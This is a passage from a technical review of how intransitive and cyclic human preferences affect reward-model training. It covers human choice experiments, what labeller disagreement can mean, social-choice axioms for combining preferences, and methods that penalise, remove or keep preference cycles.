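A Bradley-Terry reward model learns three equal scores for both the 60% and 90% cycles in the last two rows. A ranking that changes between comparisons but is always transitive could explain the 60% cycle but not the 90% one.

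### Experiments on people

Most of the human evidence comes from choices between gambles. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. He expected some people's choices to form a cycle, because they would ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but go by probability when comparing the two ends of the list.

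Tversky pretested 18 students, kept the eight who showed signs of intransitive preference, and had them choose between the options in every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024, *Violations of transitive preference*). By his test, five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the test, and by their corrected version only one student did. Using more accurate methods, Ranyard and colleagues find that three did.

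Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality instead. Six of Tversky's eight participants had observed rates that violated it, but only one of them did so significantly. Four of 107 data sets from other studies, each pooling many people, violated it significantly, and about five would be expected to by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles and repeating each pair 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting data sets, both from the same student, violated the inequality significantly. The test had reasonable power, since it rejected 77% of data sets simulated from random points outside the model.

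Their experiment also shows that counting cycles reveals little about how well the data fit the mixture model. The two significant data sets contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of 200. Twelve others contained more than 29, and six of those fitted the model perfectly.

But a good fit does not prove that people are transitive. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argues that the triangle inequality can hold even when most people have cyclic preferences. For example, if half of a group cycles in one direction and half in the other, each option in a pair is chosen 50% of the time and the inequality holds easily. Birnbaum also argues that the statistical test assumes a person's repeated answers are independent of one another, which other data contradict.

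He instead proposes asking each person the same three questions twice and estimating an error rate for each question. Random errors rarely produce the same cycle twice. A person who answered by coin toss would have a 1 in 64 chance of giving a particular cycle both times.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had collected suitable data from 100 people on 11 triples of gambles. In one triple, each gamble had three equally likely prizes, in pounds: X paid 15, 15 or 3, Y always paid 10, and Z paid 27, 5 or 5. Both times they were asked, 26 people chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Birnbaum estimates that 51% of the participants truly had this cyclic preference, and finds convincing cycles in two other triples, at 34% and 38%. His model fits the first triple badly but the other two well. His estimates average 18% over all 11 triples. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive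 preferences or choice errors?*, welcomed the reanalysis as general support for the original finding.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate noise from preference. People make more errors and tend to decide slowly when two options are close in value. In this method, a person reveals a preference for A over B if, for every time limit, they choose A within the limit at least as often as B. One participant's choices formed a cycle at rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times confirmed only two of the three preferences. Another participant's choices formed a cycle at 65%, 90% and 60%, and the response times confirmed all three.

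Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 people. It determined every preference in 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average, 19% and 14% of those cycles, respectively, were truly intransitive. They conclude that no transitive model with noise can explain these cases. This conclusion assumes that the noise averages out to zero and that a stronger preference always means a faster choice.

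The dispute has narrowed since 2011. Ranyard and colleagues report strong evidence, across Tversky's experiment and four replications, against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. So most people choose transitively even when an experimenter is trying to provoke cycles, but a substantial minority probably have real cycles in their preferences. But all these experiments used gambles with a few visible numbers. A labeller who weighs accuracy against tone in two long answers faces a different kind of trade-off, so the percentages may not apply.

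### Reading an agreement rate

Dataset builders often summarise noise by how often two labellers agree. If each independently picks option A over option B with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 52% when p is 60% and 82% when p is 90%, so agreement slightly above one half is normal when a preference is weak but real.

An agreement rate averaged over many pairs is harder to interpret. A rate of 75% could mean that labellers split about 85 to 15 on every pair, or that they are unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly split on the other half. In the second case, a developer would gain a lot from finding the evenly split pairs, and more labels on the unanimous pairs would be wasted.

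Some of the disagreement comes from individuals who answer the same question differently the second time. In the triple of gambles where Butler and Pogrebna found the most cycles, between 58% and 63% of participants, depending on the question, gave the same answer both times. Only 32 of the 100 participants repeated all three answers.

### What a 50-50 split can mean

Suppose half of the labellers choose A and half choose B. They may be indifferent, unable to compare the two, careless, or firm in opposing preferences. Most labelling tasks force a choice, so every recorded answer looks like a strict preference. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that forcing a choice imposes completeness on each answer, so an experiment that does this can never test transitivity alone.

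*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly what anonymous forced choices can't determine. In its model, a person's true response to a pair is +1 (prefers A), −1 (prefers B) or 0 (a non-answer, such as a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare). When forced to choose, a person whose true response is 0 picks A or B with equal probability. Three numbers describe the pair: the average response μ, the share of non-answers α, and the variance τ between people's average responses, which measures lasting disagreement.

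Anonymous binary labels reveal only μ. Any α and τ of at least 0 fit the same labels as long as

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

At a 50-50 split, μ = 0, so α could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could τ if there are no non-answers. Even if 70% choose A, so that μ = 0.4, up to 60% of responses could be non-answers. This maximum occurs when 40% of the labellers prefer A and the other 60% toss coins and split evenly. More labels of the same kind would not distinguish between these possibilities, because they all produce identical data.

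### Richer questions

Two changes to the task recover the missing numbers. The first is to show some pairs to the same person twice, and the second is to offer a "no preference" button. Three extreme explanations of a 50-50 split then look different:

| Cause of the split | Same person agrees with herself | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers or misreads the responses | 50% | 0% |
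| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ is twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with herself. If 70% of people choose A, two different people disagree 42% of the time. If one person disagrees with herself only 20% of the time, τ is 0.44, and much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that the two labels from one person don't have to be about the same pair. A dataset that records which labels came from the same person can be enough to estimate how much people's preferences vary. Most practical methods cannot estimate this from anonymous labels.

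Doing this for every pair would be expensive. Suppose a developer wants to know whether to average out the disagreement on a single pair, personalise the model or ask further questions, and the true values of α and τ lie 0.1 from her cut-offs. For 95% confidence, the guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 1,000 labels with the button. Their simulations needed only 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds, but even that is too many for each pair in a large dataset. A developer could more realistically measure these quantities for a sample, or for groups of similar pairs.

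The button does not separate indifference from incomparability. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes two reasons why a person may not rank a pair. She may have one utility function but be unable to notice differences below some threshold, or she may have several conflicting utility functions, such as one for accuracy and one for kindness.

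A large enough small improvement can help distinguish incomparability from a difference too small to notice. Let d be the smallest difference in utility that a person notices. If she cannot separate A from B, their utilities differ by at most d. A barely noticeable improvement to A might still leave it within d of B, so failing to choose would not rule out a threshold. An improvement of more than 2d must put A noticeably ahead of B. If she still cannot choose, a threshold does not explain it, and incomparability becomes the better explanation. The developer has to put these questions to the same person, because a group split between firm supporters of A and of B would also stay split after the improvement.

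Rankings of three or more responses can reveal groups of labellers that pairwise comparisons hide. Suppose that half of the labellers rank three responses ABC and half rank them CBA. Every pair splits 50-50, exactly as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common, but complete rankings distinguish the two groups. Raheja and Pochhi report more generally that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden types of labeller in a population, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

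A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so it hides any cycles in a person's preferences. Ranking the options may also change the person's later answers. Butler and Pogrebna's participants ranked each triple between the two rounds of paired choices. For the triple with the most cycles, 59 people's choices formed the main cycle before the ranking, and 39 people's did after it. There was no comparison group that skipped the ranking, so practice could also explain the fall.

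### What noise does to a transitivity penalty

In a model that learns a separate probability for each pair, a penalty for cycles can do good or harm. Suppose that people truly prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 69% of the time, but the only three labels happen to be A over B, B over C and C over A. A model that copies the labels predicts 100%, 100% and 0% for these preferences, so its errors are 40, 40 and 69 percentage points. A strong penalty for cycles corrects some of this noise by moving all three predictions to 50%, which cuts the errors to 10, 10 and 19 points.

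Now suppose that each option really beats the next 90% of the time and that the developer has 20 labels per pair. The observed rates will typically be within about 7 points of the truth, which is close enough to learn the pattern. The same penalty erases that pattern by moving every prediction to 50%, which is 40 points from the truth.

The right strength therefore depends on the amount of evidence for the cycle. For a 60% cycle, a developer needs about 32 labels per pair to have an even chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that no set of scores fits. For a 90% cycle, a handful is enough. A penalty with a fixed weight on each triple does not adjust for this. Okahara and colleagues' more flexible method splits the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part. Its prior pushes the cyclic part towards zero when the evidence for it is weak and leaves it largely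 intact when the evidence is strong. They tested the method on simulations and records of dominance contests between animals, so its value for preference labels is still unknown.

Incomparability causes a different problem, because forced choices can make it look like a cycle. Suppose a person cannot compare B with A or with A+, a slightly better version of A that she always prefers to A. Her preferences contain no cycle. But if she has to choose and tosses a coin whenever she has no preference, she will pick both B over A+ and A over B a quarter of the time. These choices form a cycle with her real preference for A+ over A.

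Removing that cycle does not recover her preferences. If she picks A+ over A 95% of the time and splits evenly on the other two pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B halfway between A and A+. These scores predict that she will choose A+ over B 66% of the time, although she has no preference between them, and A+ over A only 79% of the time, which understates her preference for A+. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the error bars around these wrong estimates. A "no preference" button would have kept the false cycle out of the data.

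## Combining the comparisons of many people

A dataset of comparisons can contain a cycle even if every labeller has transitive preferences and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that three labellers rank three responses like this:

| Labeller | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

These are the same rankings as in the example of the professor with three meeting places, except that each now belongs to a different person. A again beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. More labels from the same people would only confirm the cycle. If three people each ranked the three options at random, they would produce such a cycle one time in 18.

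A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on equally many comparisons of each pair gives the three responses equal scores, as it did for the 60% cycle. But the tie depends on the sampling. If the labellers' preferences stay the same but the developer collects twice as many labels for A against B as for each of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores are 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. The model then ranks A over C and C over B, although two of the three labellers disagree with each of those judgements.

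Whether the cycle is visible to a reward model depends on the model's features, the numbers that represent each response. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same two-to-one cycle as an example. If A and C have identical features, the model must score them equally. Together, A and C win half of their comparisons with B, so the model gives all three responses the same score. Richer features that separate A from C reveal the cycle, but no set of scores can fit it.

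In tests on people's preferences among jokes and among kinds of sushi, Dong and colleagues found that richer features reduced the loss from merging different responses but increased the loss from preferences that no scores fit. The total was often lowest for a medium-sized set of features. Its rise with larger sets probably came from imperfect fitting, because a model can do as well as before without using the extra features.

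### Axioms for combining preferences

Completeness, transitivity and independence apply to the preferences of a single agent. Social choice theory has a second family of axioms, about how a group's ranking should depend on the rankings of its members. Two of them matter most here:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the group ranking is that one.

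The second axiom requires nothing when the majorities form a cycle.

A reward model that can give each response any score satisfies the first axiom but not the second. If every pair is compared equally often, its scores rank responses by total wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify this as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality if every labeller is transitive. When everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to that response. A therefore wins at least as often as B against every other response and wins every comparison with B, so it ranks higher.

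*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the reward model does not rank the majority's favourite first. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three others rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the majority ranking is blue, red, green. But red wins 7 comparisons in total, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model puts red first.

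Without green, blue would win. Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green could be a slightly worse paraphrase of the red response. Adding a slightly worse copy of a losing response can therefore make that response win. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates in the data, though the developer then has to decide which responses count as similar.

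The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule for combining people's rankings that always produces a complete and transitive group ranking must violate at least one of three conditions. These are Pareto optimality, the absence of a dictator, and the requirement that the order of two options depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates the third condition, as green's effect on red and blue shows. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to training on human feedback.

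### How a unanimous preference can lose

Reward models in practice don't have a free score for each response. They compute scores from features, using the same parameters for every response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. This describes a reward model built on a frozen language model, where the developer trains only the final layer. Each labeller also ranks responses by a weighted sum, with weights of their own. The developer chooses the weights that minimise

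Σ n(A over B) · ℓ(r(B) − r(A))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of responses, n(A over B) is the number of labellers who prefer A to B, and r is the score. With ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^t), this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

Ge and colleagues prove that for every loss in a broad class, there are responses and labellers for which the fitted scores violate both axioms. The class includes every strictly convex ℓ and every convex ℓ that never decreases, provided that ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0). The failure needs no noise and no missing data, since the developer has every labeller's full ranking. (The published proof contains one wrong value, which can be corrected without affecting the result.)

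A small example, adapted from the proof, has two features. Labellers 1 and 2 give them weights of 1 and 3, and labeller 3 gives them weights of −1 and 0:

| Response | Features | Labellers 1 and 2 | Labeller 3 | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All three labellers prefer D to C, but the fitted model ranks C above D. The majority ranking is A, B, D, C, so the model also violates pairwise majority consistency.

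The large differences between A, B and the other two responses almost completely determine the fitted weights, which are 0.34 and 0.19. C and D are so similar that their scores stay close together whatever the weights are, and the loss on that pair stays close to ln 2. Scoring D above C would reduce the loss on that pair by about 0.001 per labeller and raise it on the other pairs by about 0.005 in total. The loss depends on the size of each score gap as well as its direction, so a unanimous preference between similar responses has little effect on the fitted weights.

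Disagreement among the labellers also limits the size of the weights. If all three had the same ranking, the developer could multiply the weights by a large number until every pair was right by a wide margin. But labeller 3 disputes most of the pairs, so wide margins on those pairs would produce a large loss on labeller 3's comparisons.

### Rules that use majorities

One fix is to train on the majority's choice for each pair instead of the individual votes. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do this and treat the minority's labels as noise. Ge and colleagues prove that the resulting loss satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever some set of weights can produce the majority ranking.

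But they also prove that any rule of this kind must violate Pareto optimality for some group of labellers if its output has to come from a weighted sum. There may be no weights that produce the majority ranking, in which case the rule has to reverse some pair. The rule uses only which side of each pair the majority favoured, and some set of labellers with those same majorities is unanimous on the pair it reverses.

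The rule that Ge and colleagues propose therefore uses unanimous preferences as well. It is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it works as follows:

1. Count how many other responses each response beats by majority. This is its Copeland score.
2. For first place, consider only responses that some set of weights can rank first while keeping every unanimous preference in the right order. Choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
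3. Fill second place in the same way, with first place fixed, and continue down the list.

In the example, the Copeland scores are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for D and 0 for C. The weights 1 and 3 produce that order, so the rule returns A, B, D, C. In general, the rule satisfies both axioms. It always puts a response first if more than half of the labellers do, and the winner stays first if a labeller moves it up their ranking.

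Filling each place in the ranking requires a linear program for every candidate tried, so the number of programs can grow with the square of the number of responses. The rule also requires data on which response the majority prefers in every pair and whether anyone disagrees. Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain this information, since most have one or a few labels per pair. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating it by sampling, and they present their results as a way to compare methods rather than as a replacement for current training.

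### Treating principles as voters

A model that violates unanimous preferences may do little harm when there are hundreds of labellers, because they rarely all agree. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies the theory to a case where unanimity is common. Some developers have people or models compare responses according to a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each principle acts as a voter. A model that violates Pareto optimality can then give a higher score to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another.

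Hollender and Kraiczy assume that each principle corresponds to a direction in the feature space, so that a response's helpfulness, for instance, is a weighted sum of its features. They first show that a more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem, at least in the worst case. Polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can violate both axioms, and neural networks with one hidden layer, whose width is fixed at any value of two or more, can violate Pareto optimality if their parameters are bounded.

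The construction for polynomials uses two principles that disagree on every pair of responses except one, which consists of two nearly identical responses. It places the other responses so that the best scores for the disputed pairs determine the polynomial completely, and the polynomial then gives the higher score to the wrong one of the two similar responses. The construction needs more responses for polynomials of higher degree, with 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

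Their positive result is that minimising a loss such as Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality, even on pairs outside the training data, if the reward is linear, the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, and every pair of responses is the same distance apart. With data this symmetric, and the overall size of the weights held fixed, the loss for each principle depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and that principle's direction. If the fitted weights put some unanimous preference in the wrong order, turning them towards the preferred direction would bring them closer to every principle's direction and lower every part of the loss, so those weights could not have been the minimum.

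The abstract of the conference version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* presented even coverage as enough to recover the axioms. The November 2026 revision proves that even coverage is not enough if the distances vary, and that pairwise majority consistency can fail even when coverage is even and the distances do not vary.

A developer can easily make the distances equal by rescaling each difference between two responses to length 1 before computing the loss. In the four-response example, this puts D above C, but it also puts B above A, although two of the three voters prefer A. Covering the directions evenly is harder, because each direction has to be the difference between two real responses. The developer has to either collect more comparisons or give rare directions more weight, which also magnifies any errors in their labels. The theorem describes an ideal,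 continuous dataset, and how many comparisons would come close enough is an open question.

### Writing the axioms in as constraints

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes the features and comparisons as given and imposes the axioms directly. The score of each response c in the data is the weighted sum of its features plus its own correction ε(c). A linear program then finds the smallest total correction for which the preferred response in every unanimous or majority pair outscores the other by at least a fixed margin. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority pairs to break it, but never a unanimous one.

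A solution always exists, because the corrections could produce any ranking by themselves. The guarantee covers only responses in the dataset, because a new response has no correction. Only the weights can score it, and they may violate both axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each pair that the weights alone get wrong or rank by too small a margin.

They tested the method on a dataset in which groups of five people ranked four written statements on a question of public debate. Using samples of 500 questions, they counted how often the weights alone reversed a preference:

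| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Constraints plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The first row suggests that the failure described in Ge and colleagues' theorem happens with real preferences, though not often. The improvement in the second row is large, but both rows measure agreement with the comparisons used for fitting. Someone who wants to use the weights on new responses would need the same figures for questions left out of the training data.

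### Whether one ordering is the right target

All of these methods produce one complete ranking for everybody. This is sensible if labellers share a standard and sometimes misapply it. If they disagree because their values differ, the rule for combining their labels determines whose values prevail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument that such disagreement is irreducible, and that developers should therefore look for a principled way to combine preferences instead of a single true preference.

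On that view, pairwise majority consistency loses much of its appeal. In the four-response example, it gives labellers 1 and 2 their exact ranking and satisfies labeller 3's preferences only where all three agree. Hollender and Kraiczy object that when two groups hold opposing views, a shift in one group's share from 51% to 49% transfers the whole result to the other group, where many people would prefer a compromise. The Borda count produces a compromise, but Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that it favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

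Neither rule can take into account how strongly people feel, because rankings and choices between pairs don't record it. Pareto optimality is easier to defend, because ignoring a unanimous preference benefits nobody.

An alternative is to rank A above B only when everyone prefers A, and otherwise to leave the two unranked. This relation is transitive and Pareto optimal but incomplete, and responses on which people firmly disagree are incomparable for the group. But a large group agrees on very little, and in the three-person cycle at the start of this section, the relation ranks nothing. It would rank more pairs if the voters were a handful of principles instead of a large group of people.

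Another option is to keep several complete orderings. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train a separate reward model for each group of labellers, then show users several answers or choose the policy that best fits a user's stated preferences. They also report a concern that personalised models may reinforce what users already believe. Separate models don't settle questions where the answer given to one person affects others, such as whether to help with a dangerous request.

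Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ordering. His main examples come from population ethics, where plausible principles together rank possible populations in a cycle. He proves that leaving only one comparison in such a cycle open never removes the contradiction. In the three-person cycle, if a developer keeps A over B and B over C but leaves C against A undecided, transitivity still implies A over C, which contradicts the majority's preference for C over A. She has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open.

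Eckersley says the harder problem is what such a system should do when it has to choose between options it cannot rank. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a better option, or treat the options as equally good, but he considers none of these ideal.

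## Penalising cycles, cleaning them from the data, or keeping them

Preference cycles can occur when a model reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer, but not when a reward model gives each response one score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes pairwise models in which a network receives the prompt and both responses as one text and outputs the log-odds that the first is better. The network's prediction for A against C need not be consistent with its predictions for A against B and B against C. Even the order of the two responses can affect the result, and shuffling them during training reduces this problem without removing it.

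The same goes for a language model that a developer uses as a judge. *Taming the Judge* (2025) cites Kimi K2 as a large model trained partly on its own pairwise comparisons, and lists cycles among the flaws that limit such feedback. A developer who finds cycles in a model's comparisons can penalise them, clean the model's training data, or keep the cycles and train the policy differently.

### A loss over several answers

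The usual loss, −ln P(winner beats loser), is computed separately for each comparison, so a flexible enough model minimises it by matching the observed rate for every pair, even if those rates form a cycle. If the data compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the model's prediction for A against C doesn't affect the loss.

A term that rewards transitivity therefore has to combine at least three predictions. For example, the consistency function φ of Pres and colleagues is −1 if the answers to the three questions about A, B and C form a cycle and 0 otherwise.

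Let p, q and r be the model's probabilities for A over B, B over C and C over A. If it answers the three questions independently, the chance of a cycle is

pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)

and the expected value of φ is minus this number. Pres and colleagues give three ways to use it in training:

- *Hard constraint*: the chance of a cycle must be exactly zero. At least one of p, q and r must then be 1 and at least one must be 0, so the model has to be certain about two of the three pairs. Even a Bradley-Terry model breaks this rule, because it gives every outcome some probability.
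- *Soft penalty*: the developer adds the chance of a cycle, times a weight, to the loss.
- *Posterior regularisation*: the developer penalises the KL divergence between the model's answers and the closest distribution of answers that never contains a cycle. (The preprint has a plus sign where the standard method has a minus, which would reward inconsistency.)

For a triple, the closest distribution without cycles is the model's own with the cyclic sets of answers removed and the rest scaled up to add to one. The divergence is −ln(1 − chance of a cycle), which is the semantic loss from the work on logical rules. In practice, one can approximate this by sampling the three answers many times, discarding the cyclic sets and training on the others. Pres and colleagues cite earlier projects on factual consistency that did something similar.

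### Three penalties on a triple

A penalty can measure a violation by the chance of a cycle or by a hinge, a function that stays at zero until a condition fails and then grows with the size of the failure. A simple hinge for weak stochastic transitivity is the amount by which the smallest of p, q and r exceeds one half, or by which the largest falls below it. A third option is the square of the summed log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A.

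| A over B, B over C, C over A | Chance of a cycle | Hinge | Squared log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.730 | 0.40 | 43.5 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.280 | 0.10 | 1.48 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 60%, 5% | 0.170 | 0 | 4.55 |
| 90%, 90%, 1.2% | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

All three penalties are large for the 90% cycle, but they differ for indifference. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is coherent, yet its first penalty is 0.25, almost as high as for the 60% cycle. This is because three preferences set by coin toss form a cycle a quarter of the time.

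Penalising cycles can make a model predict a preference that isn't in the data. Suppose people split evenly on all three pairs of A, B and C, and the training loss is the sum of the average loss on each pair plus a weighted penalty on the chance of a cycle. If the penalty's weight is below 4, predicting 50% on every pair still gives the lowest loss. At a weight of 6, the loss is lower if the model predicts that A and C each beat B 79% of the time.

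The squared log-odds penalty is zero for indifference, but it also penalises some transitive rates. In the fourth row, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. This is not a cycle, but its penalty is three times that of the 60% cycle. The penalty is zero on every triple only when a set of scores fits the rates, so as its weight grows, the pair model approaches a Bradley-Terry model. A developer who wants that result can get it more easily by training a model that gives each response one score. The penalty is more useful at a moderate weight, where strong evidence can still override it.

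The three penalties also treat a real 90% cycle very differently when their weights are large:

- The chance of a cycle pushes the model towards certainty on two of the pairs, one of them against the 90% majority.
- The hinge leaves two pairs at 90% and moves the third to 50%. All three choices of the third pair are equally good, so the outcome depends on accidents of training.
- The squared log-odds move every pair to 50%.

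The hinge comes closest to penalising only violations of transitivity. But its penalty falls to zero as soon as one majority in the cycle disappears, so it leaves predictions that no set of scores could reproduce.

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists projects from 2019 and 2020 that added a penalty for broken logical rules to the loss when training models to answer questions or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In those tasks a broken rule means that at least one answer is wrong, whereas a cycle in preferences may be a correct prediction of what people choose.

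### From triples to a whole set of responses

A thousand responses to one prompt contain 166,167,000 triples. For the squared log-odds, a developer can check only the 498,501 triples that include one chosen response, R. The sum around any other loop A, B, C equals the total of the sums around the three loops R, A, B, then R, B, C, then R, C, A, because the terms that involve R cancel. If the sums around all the loops through R are zero, so are the sums around all the others.

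No such shortcut works for the hinge, because R might beat every other response. Then no cycle would pass through R, even if there were many cycles among the others.

An older method removes the need to list triples for the squared penalty. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced HodgeRank, the split into a ranking part and a cyclic part on which Okahara and colleagues build. When there is a value for every pair, the calculation is short. Each option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting itself as zero. The differences between the scores are the ranking part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time:

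| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| A over C | 0.41 | 1.74 | −1.33 |

With three options, the cyclic part is always the same size for every pair. With N options, the squared loop sums over all triples add up to N times the sum of the squared cyclic parts over all pairs. The developer can therefore compute the whole penalty for a thousand responses from 499,500 pairs.

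The word "cyclic" is misleading here, because a large cyclic part doesn't mean that people choose in a cycle. It measures how badly scores fit the log-odds. In the example, the majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C, but the cyclic part still makes up 54% of the squared log-odds. Xing's 4.2% for the Chatbot Arena votes is the same kind of share.

Longer cycles need separate attention only when some pairs have not been compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If A and C have also been compared, one triple must be cyclic: A, C and D if A wins, or A, B and C if C wins. If neither A and C nor B and D have been compared, there is no complete triple to check. Liu and colleagues illustrate such a case and therefore test larger groups. HodgeRank assigns such a loop to a third, "harmonic" part. According to Okahara and colleagues, this part is zero if, in every loop of four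 or more options, at least two options that are not neighbours on the loop have also been compared.

HodgeRank finds its scores by solving linear equations, which is much easier than finding the ranking that reverses the fewest comparisons. Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical, since ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

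HodgeRank, the easy method, can give a different ranking from the one that overrules the fewest verdicts. In Xing's example, the preference rates are transitive and the ranking A, B, C reverses no majority, but HodgeRank puts B first, as the Bradley-Terry model does. A developer who wants to remove cycles therefore has to decide whether to minimise the number of verdicts she overrules or the squared error in the log-odds.

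### Replacing the labels with a ranking

REPAIR, a method from Liu and colleagues, changes the labels instead of the loss. For each response, it computes a win-loss rate, which is the response's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it took part in. It ranks the responses by this rate and replaces the original labels for training with the comparisons that the ranking implies, including pairs that nobody labelled.

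They tested it on human comparisons of text summaries. The original labels were already consistent, with no cycle in 98.4% of sampled groups of five, so Liu and colleagues flipped 10% of them at random, which lowered the figure to 87.6%. REPAIR turned the 14,800 noisy comparisons into 30,900 consistent ones. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each set and tested it on 200 new cases:

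| Training data | Groups of five without a cycle | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 81.1% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
| Noisy labels | 91.9% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| REPAIR | 95.4% | 91.2% | 70.1% |

Answers given by coin toss would leave 12% of groups of five without a cycle. The noisy labels account for most of the improvement in consistency and all of the improvement in agreement with people. REPAIR then makes the model more consistent but no more accurate. A second test, on ranking documents by relevance, gave a similar result. The share of groups without a cycle rose from 86.7% to 91.3%, while agreement with the reference labels, which came from GPT-3.5, rose only from 74.7% to 75.0%.

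Consistency is still useful if other software relies on it. A sorting algorithm saves comparisons by assuming transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, it places A above C without comparing them. Liu and colleagues used their document models inside such an algorithm, and the correlation between its ranking and the reference ranking rose from 0.58 to 0.61 with REPAIR.

The experiment favours REPAIR because nearly all the cycles came from labels that Liu and colleagues had flipped, so a ranking is closer to the truth than the labels are. In a real cycle, where each of three options beats the next 90% of the time, equal numbers of comparisons would make all three win-loss rates zero, leaving the method no ranking to train on. With slightly unequal numbers, it could produce a complete ranking from an accident of sampling.

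### Dropping the labels that conflict

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filters labels instead of replacing them. Qwen2.5-Max, a strong language model, compared pairs of answers that 14 other models gave to the same questions, judging each pair in both orders. Yu and colleagues recorded a preference if it chose the same answer both times and a tie otherwise.

The filter works on groups of three or more answers in which a chain of preferences and ties leads from any answer to any other. Within each group, it ranks the answers by the number of others they beat or tied with. It then keeps only the original verdicts that agree with this ranking, about 80% of them.

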